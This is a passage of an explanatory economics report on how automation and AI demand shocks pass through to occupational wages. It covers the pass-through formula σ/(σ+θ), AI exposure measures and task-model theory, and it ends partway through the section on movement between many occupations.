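# How automation and AI exposure pass through to wages across occupations

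## What wage pass-through means and how it is calculated

Wage pass-through is the share of a demand shock to an occupation that becomes a change in the occupation's relative wage. Changes in employment absorb the rest. A demand shock is a shift in how much employers would pay for an occupation's work. This report focuses on shocks from automation (robots, machinery and conventional software) and artificial intelligence (AI), though foreign trade and an aging population can also cause them. When software takes over part of what bookkeepers do, employers will no longer pay as much for the same number of bookkeepers. The whole loss falls on pay if every bookkeeper stays, but pay falls by less if some leave for other work, because bookkeepers become scarcer. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimated that 20 to 50% of such a shock passes through to wages in the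 United States, depending on the occupation.

### Occupations, tasks and two kinds of wage

Economists who study technology treat an occupation, such as accountant or welder, as a collection of tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability to perform tasks. The distinction matters for pay because machines take over tasks, while workers keep their skills when they change jobs.

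*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Routine tasks can be manual, like moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, or cognitive, like the repetitive calculating and record-keeping of bookkeepers and cashiers. The paper gives driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check as examples of nonroutine tasks. Machines now do both, but they learned how from data, not from rules written by a programmer. Routine tasks are therefore the ones conventional software and machinery can take over, but they are no longer the only tasks machines can do.

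Pass-through concerns relative wages, meaning pay in one occupation compared with pay in others. Relative wages can fall while real wages, meaning what pay will buy, rise. If real wages rise by 5% on average and one occupation falls 3% behind the average, its workers are still about 2% better off. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, simulated the spread of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Real wages rose in every occupation, but they rose least for scientific technicians and administrative workers, whose relative wages therefore fell. In Fan's model, growth in total output raises all wages by the same proportion, so it does not change relative wages.

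### Supply and demand for one occupation

The split between pay and employment depends on two numbers. One is the demand elasticity, σ, which measures how readily the economy substitutes one occupation's work for another's. If σ is 1.34, employers want 1.34% fewer workers in an occupation when its relative wage rises by 1%. Equivalently, each 1% fall in the number of workers raises the relative wage employers will pay by 1/1.34, or about 0.75%.

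The supply elasticity, θ, is the percentage change in an occupation's workforce when its relative wage changes by 1%. It is finite because people are not interchangeable. In Fan's model, workers differ in how productive they would be in each occupation, so a small pay cut moves only those who were nearly as well off elsewhere. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, instead model the choice of occupation using the wage, a personal liking for particular occupations, and a switching cost that depends on both the job the worker leaves and the one they enter. In both models, the workforce shrinks gradually as pay falls.

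Write dln w for the proportional change in the occupation's relative wage, dln L for the proportional change in its employment, and s for the shock, measured as the wage change that would follow if nobody changed jobs. Demand then gives

dln w + (1/σ) dln L = s

and supply gives

dln L = θ dln w.

Putting the second equation into the first yields dln w × (1 + θ/σ) = s, and therefore

dln w = s × σ/(σ + θ).

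The pass-through rate is σ/(σ + θ). Fan uses σ = 1.34 and θ = 3.12 for United States occupations, which gives a rate of 1.34/4.46, or 0.30.

A shock that would cut pay by 10% if employment stayed fixed lowers the wage by about 3.0% once employment adjusts. Employment falls by 3.12 times as much, about 9.4%. The demand equation gives the same result, since a 9.4% fall in employment raises the wage employers will pay by 9.4/1.34, or 7.0%, which offsets seven of the ten points. Saying that 70% of a shock "goes into employment" therefore means that the fall in employment offsets 70% of the pay cut for the workers who stay, not that 70% of workers leave.

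At one extreme, if workers cannot change occupation, θ is zero, the pass-through rate is 1, and the wage falls by the full 10% while employment does not change. At the other extreme, if workers move freely, θ grows without limit, pass-through approaches zero, the relative wage does not change, and employment falls by 13.4% (10% times σ). Carpena and Galle describe this second case as one where people are equally good at every occupation, so losing work in one of them has no effect on the distribution of pay. An unchanged wage is therefore weak evidence that a technology did not affect an occupation, because a large shock may have changed employment instead.

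The same algebra runs in reverse. Given a wage change and an employment change that both result from the shock, the pass-through rate is

dln w / (dln w + dln L/σ).

Fan calculates rates for individual occupations in this way, using employment changes from the estimated model. The calculation needs a value of σ from another source, and the result is sensitive to that value. If wages fall by 3.0% and employment falls by 9.4%, pass-through is 30% when σ is 1.34, but 22% when σ is 0.9 and 39% when σ is 2.

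The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it makes the strong assumptions that everyone who leaves the occupation finds work in another one and that wages in those other occupations don't change. The second assumption fails when a technology affects many similar occupations at once. In that case, the single number θ has to be replaced with a table of elasticities between pairs of occupations. The formula also applies only to shifts in demand. If workers leave an occupation for their own reasons, its employment falls and its wage rises, so the ratio above can't be interpreted as a pass-through rate.

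### Two ways to measure the shock

A demand shock can be measured as the change in the wage that employers would pay for the existing workforce, as in the formula above, or as the change in the number of workers they would want at the existing wage. When σ is 1.34, a 10% fall in the wage offered is equivalent to a 13.4% fall in the number of workers wanted. The actual wage falls by 3.0% in either case, so pass-through is 30% by the first measure and 22% by the second.

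In general, a shift in the number of workers employers want equals σ times the shift in the wage they offer, so the wage response to each 1% shift in workers wanted is 1/(σ + θ). The choice of measure matters most when asking how a higher σ affects pay, because a higher σ reduces the wage response to a 1% shift in workers wanted but increases the response to a 1% shift in the wage offered. The table keeps θ at 3.12 and varies σ.

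| Demand elasticity (σ) | Wage fall when employers would pay 10% less for the same workers | Wage fall when employers want 10% fewer workers at the same wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 1.34 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 1.2% |

When σ is high, employers can easily do without any one occupation, so a shrinking workforce does little to raise what they will pay. A given cut in the wage offer then passes almost entirely into wages. Böhm and colleagues, who measure shocks this way, note that pass-through becomes complete as σ approaches infinity. The figures in the right-hand column fall as σ rises because a smaller change in the wage offer is then enough to change the number of workers wanted by 10%. Percentages from two studies are comparable only after converting them to the same unit. From here on, "pass-through" means σ/(σ + θ), the share of a shift in the wage offer that reaches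 wages.

### Exposure correlations and workers' own productivity gains

Much of the recent evidence on AI and pay compares occupations by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work the technology could do or is used for. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared occupations this way before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Earnings rose in highly exposed occupations and unemployment did not change. They infer that the early adjustment came mainly through wages rather than through workers moving.

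That result is not a pass-through rate. Calculating one requires knowing how far demand for each occupation shifted, and an exposure score does not establish even the direction of the shift. The wage effect alone does not determine the size of the shift either, because a 3% relative wage loss could come from a 10% demand shock at 30% pass-through or a 6% shock at 50%.

The wage difference may also have causes other than the technology. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists other ways exposed occupations may differ from the rest, including how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how well the work suits remote working, and how much it depends on immigrant workers or suffers from tariffs. Comparisons between individuals have a similar weakness. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of Danish workers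 to official pay records and found that chatbot users earned 4 to 9% more than comparable non-users, but that the whole gap existed before chatbots arrived.

In an earlier version of the same Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used the term in another sense, to mean the share of a worker's own productivity gain that reaches that worker's pay. They reported that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average and that "weak wage pass-through" helped to explain why users' earnings had not moved. The 2026 version rules out average earnings effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Users estimate the effect on their pay at between 0 and 0.5%, about a tenth of the time savings they report.

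Pass-through can describe how much an employer raises one worker's pay for extra output or how much the market changes pay across an occupation, and either can be high while the other is low. If chatbots had cut every office clerk's pay by 5%, comparing clerks who use them with clerks who don't would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard check for this kind of shared change separately. The 11 exposed occupations in their study kept a steady 20% share of Denmark's total hours and earnings, which is evidence against a large common shift there by the end of 2024, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

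### Whose wage

In the formula, w is the price of a fixed amount of work of a fixed quality. Böhm and colleagues define it as the wage rate per unit of a worker's skill in an occupation. Nobody observes that price directly. Pay records show what particular people earned, and the people in an occupation change during the shock.

The resulting error is composition bias, in which an occupation's average wage changes because different people work in it. For example, if five clerks earn $30 an hour and five earn $20, their average wage is $25. A shock then cuts everyone's wage by 10%, to $27 and $18. If three of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average for those who remain is $24.43, so the occupation's wage appears to have fallen by about 2% even though each remaining clerk lost 10%. If three of the higher-paid clerks leave instead, the average is $20.57 and the apparent loss is about 18%.

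In practice the bias can be large. Fan estimated the effect of automation on United States wages up to 2019 in two ways. When Fan compared occupations' average wages over time, wages in the most exposed occupations fell by 30 log points (about 26%) relative to unexposed ones. When Fan followed the same workers within the same occupation, the relative fall was 60 log points (about 45%). Fan's explanation is that the workers who stayed in automated occupations were more productive there than those who left, as in the first version of the clerks example. If composition similarly hid half of the 3.0% wage fall in the earlier example, the calculated pass-through rate would be 18% instead of 30%.

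Following the same worker in the same job solves this problem by measuring only stayers. It leaves out workers who left, who may have lost more or less than those who stayed. The amount leavers recover by changing occupation, called the mobility gain, must be calculated separately. New hires are a third group, because an employer can change their starting pay without changing existing contracts. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used United States administrative data and found that technologies that assist workers raised the total wage bill of the affected groups, mainly because employment grew, and that new entrants' earnings rose. A wage bill combines pay and headcount, which pass-through is meant to separate. In the 10% example, the wage bill falls by about 12%, four times as much as the wage.

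## How exposure to automation and AI is measured

Most studies of technology and pay start from an exposure score because researchers don't directly observe the shock to labor demand. They have built these scores from job descriptions, patents, ratings of tasks and records of how people use chatbots. Scores for the same occupation can differ widely. Economists, for example, score low on the older measures and close to the top on some newer ones.

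### Routine-task indices

The older measures come from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook in which examiners scored occupations on what the work demands. Autor, Levy and Murnane chose five of its scales. They used two to measure routine work, based on how far a job requires working to set limits, tolerances or standards and how much finger dexterity it needs. They used the other three to measure nonroutine work, based on the job's demands for mathematics, directing and planning activities, and coordinating eye, hand and foot.

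In 2013, Autor and Dorn combined the five scales into one index. They averaged the two routine scales into a routine score, averaged mathematics and planning into an abstract score, and took eye-hand-foot coordination as the manual score. The routine-task index is then

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(abstract) − ln(manual).

With hypothetical scores of 8 for routine work, 2 for abstract and 2 for manual, a textile machine operator's index is ln(8/(2 × 2)), or 0.69. An economist with scores of 4, 8 and 1 gets ln(4/(8 × 1)), or −0.69. The index measures routine work relative to everything else in the job, so a heavy mathematical requirement lowers an economist's score even if the economist spends much of the day on calculations that software could do. The index doesn't measure whether anyone has built a machine to do the work.

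### Patents and ratings of tasks

Webb's 2020 measure uses patents as evidence of what machines can do. Steele and Cruz (2026) describe the method in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Webb extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and from about 18,000 task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For example, the task "analyze data to identify trends" would yield the pair "analyze, data". An occupation scores high if many of the patent pairs also appear in its tasks, with extra weight for frequent and important tasks. Because companies patent hardware more readily than uses of a chatbot, physical and technical occupations tend to rank higher, and wastewater treatment operators rank first. Later patent measures separate labor-saving inventions from labor-augmenting ones.

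Other researchers asked people to judge what AI could do. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had online workers use a 23-item checklist to score 2,069 work activities on their suitability for machine learning. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) surveyed 2,000 people about whether ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, could be used for each of 52 human abilities. They then weighted each ability by its importance in each job.

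The most widely used ratings are those of Eloundou and co-authors (2024), who worked task by task. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model of mid-2023 could halve the time each of 19,265 tasks takes, at the same quality. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gives the definitions of the resulting scores. E1 is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up by itself, and E2 is the share that would also need additional software. Then

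α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, γ = E1 + E2.

If an occupation has ten tasks, three in E1 and four in E2, its exposure is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on whether the E2 tasks, which require software that hasn't been built yet, get zero, half or full weight.

Fan asked GPT-4o whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human intervention, and separately whether robots, machines and software without AI could. An occupation's score for each technology is the share of its tasks rated as doable by that technology. GPT-4o rated about a third of all tasks as doable by AI, and a similar number as doable by conventional automation.

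For economists, the model classified explaining the economic impact of policies to the public and teaching economic theory as tasks generative AI could do, but not supervising research projects. It classified none of the three as tasks conventional automation could do. Across all their tasks, Fan gives economists a score of 0.86 for AI and 0.31 for automation. Textile machine operators score 0.02 for AI and 0.51 for automation. Licensed practical nurses score 0.47 for automation, almost as high as the textile workers. It seems implausible that robots and conventional software could do nearly half of a nurse's tasks without any human involvement, and yes-or-no answers don't record uncertainty.

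Exposure scores also depend on which language model is used to produce them. Yin, Vu and Persico, cited in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), repeated the Eloundou ratings with newer language models and got notably different scores.

### Records of actual use

Since 2025, AI companies have published data on how people use their products. The Anthropic Economic Index, based on conversations with the chatbot Claude, is the best known of these datasets. A classifier assigns each conversation to the O*NET task description that most closely matches its text. Researchers then add up the conversations for each occupation's tasks.

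Massenkoff and McCrory, writing for Anthropic in 2026, combined these records with the Eloundou ratings in a measure called observed exposure. A task scores zero if it accounts for fewer than about 100 queries in the sample or if its β is below 0.5. Otherwise it scores 0.5 plus half the share of its uses that are automated (defined below), so a task with 60% automated uses scores 0.8. When task scores are averaged within each occupation, the mean across occupations is 0.08 and the maximum is 0.73, according to Steele and Cruz.

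Conversation records overcount some occupations because chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but make up 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and produce 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut estimated the link between exposure and employment, changing only the platform data changed the size of the estimate by a factor of up to 1.9, and replacing Anthropic's consumer data with its enterprise data reversed the sign.

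A classifier also has to infer which occupation a conversation belongs to. An economics professor who asks for help analyzing data is doing the O*NET activity "research topics in area of expertise". The classifier may instead label the request "analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET does not list for economics professors, so the professor's use is credited to other occupations. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

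Bick and colleagues instead survey workers about their AI use. The survey covers about 5,000 American adults a round, and four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 asked about individual tasks. Each worker names an occupation, sees its ten most important work activities, selects the ones they do, and marks those for which they regularly use generative AI. Unlike chat logs, the survey includes people who don't use AI. It misses any use that workers don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

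By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. This is the share of people who use AI for something, whereas Fan's AI score is the share of tasks AI could do alone. The two measures are close for market research analysts, whom Fan's task ratings group with economists. The analysts' usage rate over the four rounds was 79%, and the economists' AI score is 0.86. The measures are far apart for chief executives, who score only 0.28 although 80% of them use generative AI.

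### Automating and augmenting uses

Anthropic sorts Claude conversations by how much the user delegates. It counts a use as automation if the user hands over a whole task or gives only small corrections as Claude works, and as augmentation if the user is learning something, refining a piece of work with Claude, or having their own work checked. Steele and Cruz report that in August 2025, about 40% of conversations in the consumer app were automation, compared with 70% of queries that businesses sent through their own software.

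The split describes how a person works with the AI, but it is a weak guide to whether an employer will need fewer people. In one call-center experiment that Steele and Cruz cite, replies suggested by an AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%. This is augmentation because the agents still handled every call, but if the number of calls stays the same, the call center needs about 12% fewer agent hours. An economist who hands all the coding to Claude is automating that task, but may use the time saved to produce more research.

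The distinction is also hard to make from task descriptions. Eloundou and co-authors had GPT-4 rate how completely a language model could automate each task, and that score correlates at about 0.94 with β, which counts any large time saving. In the Claude data, most tasks have similar numbers of automating and augmenting uses. Steele and Cruz found a clear lean toward augmentation in only 223 of 17,659 tasks, mainly in teaching, counseling and scholarly writing.

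### How far the measures agree

Exposure measures built on similar ideas agree fairly well across occupations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and the Felten index. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou ratings and Anthropic's observed exposure across 756 occupations. Some of that agreement is built in, because observed exposure excludes the tasks that Eloundou and co-authors rated low.

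Older measures barely match the newer ones or each other. This matters for research on wages because the measures differ on whether exposed workers are well paid. Frey and Osborne (2017) estimated the probability that a machine could take over a whole job and found low-paid jobs most exposed. On the Felten and Eloundou measures, exposure rises with salary. A study using Frey and Osborne's scores would compare exposed low-wage workers with unexposed high-wage ones, and a study using Felten's would do roughly the opposite. Anything else that changed the gap between high and low pay would bias the two studies in opposite directions.

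Bick and colleagues compared six scores with the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI.

| Exposure measure | Basis | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and co-authors | AI applications matched to abilities | 0.73 |
| Eloundou and co-authors, γ | Language model plus additional software, full credit | 0.70 |
| Eloundou and co-authors, β | Language model plus additional software, half credit | 0.63 |
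| Webb | Patent text matched to task text | 0.48 |
| Eloundou and co-authors, α | Language model alone | 0.21 |
| Brynjolfsson and co-authors | Checklist for machine learning | 0.08 |

Even the best score accounts for only about half of the variation in adoption between occupations (the square of the correlation between the two). Based on their γ scores, 61% of medical secretaries and 54% of receptionists would be expected to use generative AI, but only 17% and 8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills reduce use among clerical workers. Occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to give workers more freedom over how they work. A few figures look doubtful, such as 61% adoption among construction equipment operators, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

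### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official employment projections, published its own classification of occupations by AI exposure. TechInformed reported that the classification combines five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two record the use of Claude and of Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau rated exposure as low, moderate, high or very high, and placed 206 detailed occupations in the top group.

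The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) are relative, so "very high" means only that an occupation ranks above most others. The bureau says they do not estimate the probability that employers will adopt AI, the number of workers it will replace, or its effect on productivity. They also do not separate automation from augmentation. The three theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, more than three years ago, and most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. All five also treat an occupation as a list of independent tasks, so they miss cases in which one task that AI cannot do delays the others.

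Occupations in the same exposure category can have very different employment projections. Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but the Bureau expects employment between 2025 and 2035 to fall by 5% for the representatives and grow by nearly 4% for the developers. The Bureau uses exposure estimates to choose which occupations to research first. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it then generally adjusts a projection only when there is convincing evidence for a change.

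### From a score to a demand shock

Converting an exposure score into a demand shock also requires estimates of how much of the exposed work people use AI for and how much time it saves them. Suppose AI could help with half of an occupation's work. Workers use it for 40% of that half, because for the rest, the tool's price or the time spent learning it and checking its output outweighs the gain. Where they use it, it saves 25% of their time. The labor needed per unit of output then falls by 5% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

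With an exposure score of 0.5, the wage can fall or rise depending on how much customers buy. If output stays the same, employers want 5% fewer workers at the existing wage, and the wage falls by about 1.1% with the values of σ and θ from the previous section. If lower costs lead customers to buy 8% more, employers want about 2.6% more workers, and the wage rises by about 0.6%.

The score also doesn't account for what other jobs the workers could move to. If output is unchanged but workers are half as responsive to pay, perhaps because similar occupations are also cutting jobs, the 1.1% wage loss becomes 1.7%.

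A score can still help to estimate pass-through, because the formula based on wage and employment changes doesn't require the size of the shock. Purely random errors in the score shrink both estimated changes by the same proportion, so the pass-through rate stays the same. Errors related to pay or hiring do not cancel out. For example, if a score based on chatbot records is too high for programmers, and demand for programmers was already growing for other reasons, the wage and employment estimates will include some of that growth, and the calculated pass-through rate may be too high or too low.

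## Theory: when technology lowers or raises demand for an occupation's workers

A machine that takes over part of an occupation's work affects pay in two opposite ways. It leaves workers with fewer tasks, which lowers demand for them. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Economists call these the displacement effect and the productivity effect, and an exposure score doesn't show which is larger.

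### Task displacement and the productivity gain

Acemoglu and Restrepo developed the task model, the standard framework for comparing the two effects. In this model, production requires many tasks, and each task goes to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the wage equation for the simplest case, in which no group of workers can do another group's tasks:

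dln w = (1/λ) × (dln y − d).

Here y is total output, d is the share of the group's tasks that machines take over, and λ measures how readily producers substitute one task for another. In a second equation, the average wage gain equals the share of tasks lost times the cost saving on those tasks, averaged over all workers.

Suppose λ is 1 and two groups each earn half of all labor income. Machines take over 10% of the first group's tasks and do them about 30% more cheaply. The average wage rises by 1.5% (0.5 × 10% × 30%). Solving the two equations together shows that output rises by 6.5%, so the first group's wage falls by 3.5% and the second group's rises by 6.5%. If the machines are only 5% cheaper than the workers, the average wage rises by just 0.25% and the first group's wage falls by 4.75%. Acemoglu and colleagues call such technologies "so-so" because they are just good enough to replace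 people but save little money.

The gap between the two groups is 10% in both examples because displacement determines the relative wage, while the cost saving determines how much everyone's pay rises. Workers can't change groups in this version of the model, so the 10% gap is also the demand shock defined earlier. In US data for 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the relative wages of groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation fell by about 12%.

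New technology can also create tasks for people, such as programming machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks in which workers have the advantage always raise demand for labor, while automation can lower that demand even when productivity rises.

Tools that help workers with their existing tasks have a less certain effect and can lower their relative pay. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. If producers need tasks in fairly fixed proportions, they don't want much more drilling, so the tool mostly reduces the hours they need. With λ at 0.5, a tool that makes a group 10% more productive in half of its work lowers the group's wage by about 5% relative to other groups.

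### Substitution inside the occupation and demand for its output

The simple task model uses one number, λ, to describe how producers switch between tasks. Carpena and Galle use two, one for what happens inside an occupation and one for what happens to its customers. In their model, each occupation combines workers and machines to produce a service, such as bookkeeping.

Suppose better software lowers the cost of a set of books by 1% while bookkeepers' wages stay the same. Employers switch from labor to software, so the labor needed for each set of books falls by η%, where η measures how readily machines replace workers within an occupation. Customers also buy σ% more bookkeeping because it is cheaper. Demand for bookkeepers therefore falls by η − σ percent, or rises if σ exceeds η.

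Carpena and Galle combine this with workers' movement between occupations and derive

relative wage change = (η − σ)/(η + κ − 1) × relative change in unit cost.

The numerator is the net fall in demand for workers. Improving technology makes the cost change negative, so the relative wage falls when η exceeds σ and rises when σ exceeds η. If the two are equal, the relative wage doesn't change, however much the technology improves.

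The denominator determines how strongly the wage responds. κ is the percentage change in the number of people in an occupation when its relative wage changes by 1%. The formula subtracts 1 because people who move into an occupation are on average less productive there than those already in it, so effective work grows by less than the headcount. κ − 1 therefore corresponds to the supply elasticity θ when the workforce is measured in effective work. η is also in the denominator because a lower wage encourages employers to use workers instead of machines, which limits how far the wage falls.

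As an example, suppose σ is 1.34, κ is 2 and a technology lowers an occupation's relative unit cost by 10%. If η is 2, the ratio is 0.66/3, or 0.22, and the relative wage falls by about 2.2%. If η is 0.8, the ratio is −0.54/1.8, or −0.3, and the relative wage rises by about 3%. The percentage change in the number of workers is κ times the percentage change in the relative wage, so the number falls by about 4.4% in the first case and rises by about 6% in the second.

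The table repeats the calculation for other values of κ.

| Reallocation elasticity (κ) | Relative wage change if η = 2 | Relative wage change if η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | −3.3% | +6.8% |
| 2 | −2.2% | +3.0% |
| 5 | −1.1% | +1.1% |
| 20 | −0.3% | +0.3% |

A κ close to 1 has the same effect as tying workers to their occupations, because moving people between occupations adds or removes almost no effective work. As κ grows, the wage differences disappear, as in the earlier case of free movement. Changing κ never changes the sign of these differences.

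The technological advance behind a 10% cost fall differs between the two columns, because wages are part of an occupation's costs. If machines account for 30% of costs and κ is 2, machine productivity has to rise by about 28% to cut costs by 10% when η is 2, but by about 40% when η is 0.8, since higher wages then cancel some of the saving. Carpena and Galle prove that a larger relative improvement in an occupation's machines always lowers its relative cost, so the sign of η − σ still gives the direction of the wage change.

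The formula also implies that pay and labor's share of costs can move in opposite directions. With η = 1.2 and κ = 2, a 10% fall in cost raises the relative wage by about 0.6%, but the share of the occupation's costs that goes to workers falls by about 2%. Machines do a larger part of the work, but the total amount of work has grown enough to raise pay. A falling labor share alone therefore does not show that a technology has hurt an occupation's workers.

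Real wages can fall as well as relative ones. Carpena and Galle simulated a 10% rise in machine productivity in an occupation that accounts for a tenth of spending, and its workers' real wages fell once η reached about 2. When the occupation accounted for a third of spending, the economy-wide gain was larger, and real wages fell only when η was high and the productivity improvement was small.

### Which tasks machines take over

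In the models so far, technology changes how much work employers want from an occupation, but it can also change who is able to do the work. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the average real wage of US accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour (39%), while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks' average wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43 (13%), while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

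Their explanation assumes that some tasks require expertise that only part of the workforce has, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work was mostly solving problems, so fewer people were qualified and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. More people could then do the job, and as they entered it, pay fell.

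In Autor and Thompson's formal model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. An occupation's pay rises, possibly for years, while machines take over its easier tasks, because each worker produces more. When machines can do its hardest task, anyone can enter the occupation, so pay drops abruptly and employment jumps. This pattern depends on the assumption that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, meaning that when the output gets 1% cheaper, customers buy more than 1% more of it.

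To test the idea, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in thousands of task descriptions. They scored the words in each description by how rare they are in ordinary reading and how closely they are tied to one subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". The score works reasonably well across occupations, but it rates executives too low because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency".

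They then compared the tasks listed for 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018, using a language model's numerical representations of meaning to match tasks whose wording had changed. File clerks lost 13% of their tasks, including operating a keypunch to record data on cards. On the expertise scale, one unit is a standard deviation across occupations in 1980. The lost tasks averaged −1.55, compared with 0.22 for the occupation as a whole, so their removal raised the occupation's average by 0.23.

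The table gives the wage and employment changes associated with a change in expertise and with a change in the number of tasks, each holding the other constant.

| Change in the occupation | Average wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

A change in the number of tasks looks like a demand shock, because pay and employment move together. With Fan's σ of 1.34, the second row implies a pass-through rate of about 24% (3.3/(3.3 + 14/1.34)), toward the lower end of Fan's 20 to 50% range. The formula doesn't apply to the first row, because a change in expertise changes the supply of qualified workers.

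The 24% is a rough figure because average wages can change when the mix of workers changes, even if pay for the same kind of worker does not. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects, but their estimates were too imprecise. Part of accounting clerks' 39% gain may reflect better-qualified clerks. The wage effect of losing tasks is also less certain than the effect of gaining them. When Autor and Thompson estimated the two separately, losing 10% of tasks predicted a 2.3% lower wage, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

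These comparisons don't establish that automation caused the changes, so Autor and Thompson also examined routine tasks, which made up 66% of the tasks that disappeared and 17% of those added. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks in 1977 had disappeared. Relative wages later rose in occupations where this calculation predicted more expertise and fell where it predicted less. The relationship was about equally strong for predicted gains and losses. For a given change in expertise, occupations with a larger share of routine tasks had lower wage growth, as the task model predicts.

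The employment results are weaker. Across 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no clear relationship with employment. The expected negative relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They attribute those collapses to automation and foreign trade, and note that their model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks machines can't do. Typists and bank tellers are missing from this test because all their 1977 tasks were routine, which left none to score. The expertise theory is therefore better supported for occupations that survive automation than for those it nearly eliminates.

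### What a count of exposed tasks leaves out

Two occupations can have the same share of exposed tasks and opposite wage changes. If η is 2 in one and 0.8 in the other, the earlier example gives a 2.2% relative loss and a 3% relative gain. A researcher who combined the two in equal parts into one "exposed" group would find an average gain of 0.4% and could easily conclude that the technology had no effect on pay. Even a precise estimate of the average effect would not show the larger changes within the group.

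Employment data help to distinguish the possible causes of a wage change. If wages and employment both fall, the main cause is probably lower demand for the occupation's workers, and if both rise, it is probably higher demand. Rising pay with falling employment, as for accounting clerks, suggests that fewer people can do the work, while the opposite pattern suggests that more people can.

This also matters for estimates of pass-through. Fan treats automation as a demand shock and notes that Autor and Thompson study its effect on the supply of workers instead. If automation also made some occupations easier to enter, newcomers would have lowered wages there and offset part of the fall in employment. Workers would then look less mobile than they are, and the estimated pass-through rate would be too high. If automation mainly removed simpler tasks, the estimate would be too low.

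## Theory: how moves between occupations spread a wage loss

The one-occupation formula holds wages in other occupations fixed. That is reasonable if new software affects bookkeepers alone, but not if it also affects payroll and billing clerks, whose jobs many bookkeepers would move to. The second case requires solving for the wages of all occupations together.

### From one occupation to many

Fan extends the formula to any number of occupations:

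dln w = (dln y/σ)·1 + (I + Θ/σ)⁻¹ (dln α/σ).

Here dln w and dln α are lists with one entry for each occupation. α is the share of the economy's tasks that an occupation's workers perform, so automation lowers it. Dividing dln α by σ gives the change in the wage employers would pay for the same number of workers, which is the measure of a demand shock used so far. In the first term, y is total output and **1** is a list of ones, so growth in output raises every wage by the same proportion. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

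Θ is a table of supply elasticities, with one row and one column for each occupation. The row for data analysts gives the percentage change in the number of data analysts when pay rises by 1% in each occupation in turn. The entry for their own pay is positive. The other entries, called cross-elasticities, are negative because higher pay elsewhere draws data analysts away. Each row adds up to zero, since nobody has a reason to move if all wages rise by 1%.

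The formula comes from the same demand and supply equations as before, written out for every occupation. Only the supply equation changes. The number of data analysts now depends on wages in every occupation, so its change is found by multiplying each wage change by its entry in the data analysts' row of Θ and adding the results. There are as many equations as unknown wages, and solving them together gives (I + Θ/σ)⁻¹, which Fan calls the pass-through matrix. With a single elasticity θ, it reduces to σ/(σ + θ).

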